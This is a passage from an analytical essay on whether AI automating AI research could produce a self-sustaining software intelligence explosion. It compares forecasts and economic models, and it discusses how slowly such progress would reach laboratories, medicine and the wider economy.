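The paper appeared in September 2026, before the most important evidence came out in November. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra calculated that this implied a tenfold labour uplift, and staff reported an uplift of about twelvefold. The table repeats the September calculation with these figures, still spread over 16 points. The last column uses Cotra's assumption that thinking and experiments matter equally, so research effort rises only as the square root of the labour uplift.

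| Labour uplift since February 2025 | Gain per point if only thinking counts | Gain per point if experiments count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff survey, spring 2026) | 9.1 percent | 4.4 percent |
| 10 times (Cotra's estimate) | 15.5 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 12 times (staff reports, autumn 2026) | 16.8 percent | 8.1 percent |

The middle column would put Anthropic at or just past the threshold, but the last column is the better guide. Cunningham and colleagues note that research gains less than researchers do, because their labour is only one input. Anthropic's internal models probably also score higher than Opus 4.8. If that raised the gain since February 2025 from 16 points to 24, a tenfold uplift would come to 10 percent per point in the middle column and 5 percent in the last.

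However, the condition depends on how much the next point adds, not on the average gain per point since 2025. The labour uplift that staff reported rose from fourfold to twelvefold in about seven months. If the models gained eight points in that time, each point raised the labour uplift by about 15 percent, and research effort by about 7 percent if labour and experiments count equally. Cunningham and colleagues expected the value of a point to increase in this way.

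The 15 percent threshold is about as uncertain as the 9 percent estimate. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but the same paper's 2026 estimate for all of a model's training is a tenfold gain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent. Newer figures for research effort could instead raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 31 percent.

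Reasonable choices can therefore put the loop on either side of the line. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Faster progress doesn't show that a company's software loop can sustain itself. Anthropic's progress doubled while its chips and staff were both growing, so its loop may not be able to sustain itself without that growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold for self-sustaining progress and shows that large budgets can produce rapid progress below it. A company can also cross the threshold before anyone notices a change in speed. To tell whether a company has crossed it, researchers would have to measure how much each new model helps to build the next.

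Burtsev adds that improvements can circulate between companies. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same company and 0.4 at its rival. On its own, either company would see its improvements die out, but together they would sustain them, because each improvement leads to others worth 1.1 times the original in total.

### Will AI that improves AI also improve everything else?

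Even a self-sustaining loop of algorithmic improvement could leave most of the economy unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and so feed the loop, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output but don't feed it. AI could get rapidly better at speeding up training code, proving theorems and writing software while remaining a mediocre manager or laboratory technician. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them about as much as they do now. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

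Progress within AI research could also be lopsided and stop early. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, of which AI can optimise half. Making that half ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55, and removing it completely cuts the total only to 50. Progress would then continue only if AI improved the other half. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

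They also cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In their extreme example, a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, better algorithms raise capability until their quality reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. Further improvements then do nothing without more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If their supply of chips were fixed, they might look for other kinds.

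Patel disagrees that narrow progress would stay narrow. GPT-6 is also narrow in a sense, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as Patel's video editor. Yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation, but it also works for text and images generally. Developers built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding, and these models now help in many fields.

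A critic replied that the hard part is collecting data that represent what people want. Patel answered by citing a study with Jerry Han that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

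The study supports Patel's view for abilities a model can learn from text. It covers the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Filtering can't add measurements of how cells respond to a drug, so someone still has to collect the data for physical research. The transfer Patel describes therefore probably holds for much office work and weakens as a task depends more on the physical world.

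### How much faster could AI progress become?

The *AI 2027* scenario's forecast of extremely fast progress depends largely on the step from a "superhuman coder" to a "superhuman AI researcher". The coder matches the best human programmers but lags behind people in research taste, while the researcher is as fast and numerous as the coder and also matches the best human researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reports that the scenario's supporting analysis puts the speed-up at five times for the coder and 417 times for the researcher. The analysis allows for limited computing, but it predicts that better researchers will run smaller experiments, choose better ones and waste less.

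A 417-fold speed-up is hard to justify with more thinking alone. If thinking and experiments count equally and can replace each other fairly easily (r = 0 in the economists' formula), it takes about 174,000 times as much thinking. If they replace each other less easily (r = −0.2), no amount of thinking gives more than a 32-fold speed-up. The scenario therefore depends on researchers learning much more from each experiment. TasteVal measured something close to this, and the best model it tested needed a bit less than half as much computing as the experts. That is evidence for the scenario's reasoning, but the gain is far smaller than a 417-fold speed-up would require.

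Davidson and Houlden reach more moderate results. They imagine an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That gives it 900 times as much thinking. They hold computing fixed and simulate what follows, with three uncertain quantities:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a middle estimate of 8.
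- After that, progress has about a 60 percent chance of accelerating further, at least for a while.
- Software can improve by a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion (six to 16 factors of ten) before it reaches fundamental limits. At the recent pace of overall AI progress, that is six to 16 years' worth.

They then run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
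|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20 percent | About 10 percent |

A year's worth of AI progress here means the combined progress from software and computing at the recent rate. Software has supplied about half of that, so making three years' worth of AI progress in one year through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to go from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think making 30 years' worth of AI progress in one year would need a fundamentally new approach to AI.

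These probabilities apply only after AI has automated all AI research, so they don't forecast when that will happen. The model also assumes that companies never pause to check a new system's safety, and that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily (r = 0 again). If r were −0.4, 900 times as much thinking would speed up software progress less than fivefold, well under the middle estimate of eightfold. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

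The time each round takes, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the generation time, also limits how fast an explosion could become. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Burtsev similarly finds that extra research effort can't speed up the loop indefinitely, because each gain has to pass into a new model before it can help to build the next. If each gain leads to twice as much further improvement and a new model takes three months, the effect can grow at most 16-fold a year. Physical work would slow the loop so much because it lengthens the generation time. An AI company might train a new model in weeks, but a chipmaker has to manufacture each new design before anyone can use it.

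In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, argues that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies but no sudden explosion. The reasons include the gap between benchmarks and real research, ideas that keep getting harder to find, and the exponentially growing resources needed to keep up the pace. Better AI may be one of those resources, so its help could be maintaining the pace rather than accelerating it.

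Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is much more pessimistic than the economists' central figures, which put it at about 1.7 times too weak. By the economists' method, Naam's estimate would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since February 2025. That was defensible when Naam wrote in September, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but it is harder to reconcile with the doubling METR found at Anthropic in November. Naam also cited the absence of any sign of acceleration as evidence, and warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

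Many forecasters changed their predicted dates after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that *AI 2027* was updated and that Anthropic's measured pace was several months ahead of its scenario. In August 2025, experts had given a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) had given 8 percent.

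Patel had expected superintelligence to take the better part of a decade but changed that view over about three months. Two major reasons were progress in mathematics and signs of how heavily AI companies now use AI. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures show how much work the companies give to AI, but they don't measure its value.

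In Patel's November debate, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, disagreed mainly about the software loop. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep improving itself through many factors of ten on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, and puts the chance of that in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He also expects the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates. If he is right, AI might need fewer laboratory measurements, but it would still need some.

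### Could AI change the economy before it changes science?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of AI's benefits will come from automating ordinary work, though many AI leaders expect them to come mainly through research. Private research raised American productivity by about 0.2 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and public research probably added about as much. Output per worker grew by 1.9 percent a year over the same period, so research accounts for only about a fifth of that growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the market for AI is larger outside research.

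Epoch AI also argues that a scientist's job is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, it judged that an AI with reasoning skills alone could do six, including only one of the five most important. To do the whole job, an AI would also need to operate equipment, work with colleagues and manage long projects, and an AI with those skills could do most other jobs too. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to cause large disruptions in ordinary work before it dramatically speeds up science.

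This argument is strong for laboratory science and weaker for AI research, where all the tasks are done on a computer. Epoch AI supported it partly by noting that earlier automation of programming hadn't caused research to take off, but METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened that point. Epoch AI also relied on an elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing, and with that value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Past growth shares are also a limited guide to a world with far more research than today. Epoch AI agrees that AI used only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

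Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, some people claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but also want to know how to make drug testing faster, for example by simulating some tests on computers or redesigning the rules.

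Institutions can also slow the software loop, since it needs chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. Society's ability to adapt in time may also matter more than whether an intelligence explosion happens. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on such an explosion.

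### How software progress could reach laboratories

Better AI could speed up physical research by three main routes, and they would take very different amounts of time.

The quickest way to get more lab work done is for AI to direct people who already know how to do experiments. GPT-5 did this in the cloning project, and no one had to buy a robot. In the biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about, desk work took 73 percent of the time. If staff hours are split the same way, an AI that did all the desk work would let the same people spend almost four times as long at the bench. But they would need enough bench space and instruments, and some analysts have never done bench work. Training newcomers would take longer, judging by the novices in the Active Site trial.

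Better control software could also make existing robots more useful. A laboratory can copy a program in seconds, so a skill that one robot learns could reach every robot of the same type. Software progress transfers most directly this way, but each laboratory would still have to test the program with its own instruments and liquids. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots at roughly human speed on simple household tasks, such as folding laundry. Handling living cells reliably would take longer, since mistakes with them are harder to undo.

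Money for equipment is the slowest of the three routes, but it has the largest potential. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. If it earned $20 or $200 an hour, investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI workers would help speed up production. Part of that income could go to laboratories.

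The chip industry shows how fast a physical industry can grow when investors are willing to pay. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of laboratory robots would grow 100-fold in just under four years. That is probably close to the best case, because laboratories use many specialised instruments made in small numbers, and people have to install each one.

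The table gives rough estimates, based on judgement, of how long each step would take once AI could do all the desk work of research.

| Step | Rough time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and analyse experiments for trained staff | Days to weeks | Connecting AI to a laboratory's data |
| Move staff from desks to benches | Weeks to months | Training, space and instruments |
| Improve the software of existing robots | Months | Tests with real materials |
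| Train new technicians | Months to years | Practice |
| Multiply robots and instruments tenfold | Two years or more | Manufacturing and installation |
| Build new laboratories and chip factories | Several years | Construction, power and permits |
| Bring a new drug to patients | Five to ten years | Trials and approval |

If these estimates are about right, most laboratories would do little more than move their staff and improve their robots' programs during a software explosion that lasted a year. Chemists whose reactions take hours would notice the effects first. Medicine would probably change last because, as with rentosertib, most of a drug's development comes after the design stage.

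Each step could take less time than in the past, because very capable AI would also help design factories, negotiate contracts and write applications, and people could decide to speed up approvals. But some steps can't start until others finish. For example, a laboratory can't train technicians on instruments that haven't arrived.

### What each forecaster would expect to see

The positions lead to different predictions about the next few years. The first two columns are based on what each forecaster has written or said, and the third is a judgement about what would count against each position.

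| Position | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI probably automates all AI research in 2027 or soon after, and progress then accelerates greatly | Full automation that speeds progress up only a few times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Once AI does all AI research, software progress jumps perhaps eightfold and may accelerate further before it slows | A jump of less than twofold |
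| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 | Better scores on checkable tasks without broader ability |
| Naam | Rapid progress that needs ever more chips and money | Progress that keeps accelerating after spending levels off |
| Erdil | Robots do simple chores and AI beats any game on the Steam store in 2027, with full automation around 2040 | Many factors of ten of software progress without more chips |
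| Epoch AI | AI takes over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a scientist's work | Automated laboratories while most other work stays the same |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Fast progress on checkable tasks, and slower change in medicine and other institutions | New cures arriving quickly under today's rules |

Several of these positions agree that laboratory work will remain slow. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2030 and still expect most new medicines to take years longer. A year of little progress in biology would therefore be little evidence against a software explosion. Even if AI research advanced dramatically that year, that would be little reason to expect diseases to disappear soon.

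AI companies could provide much better evidence on the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest first asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
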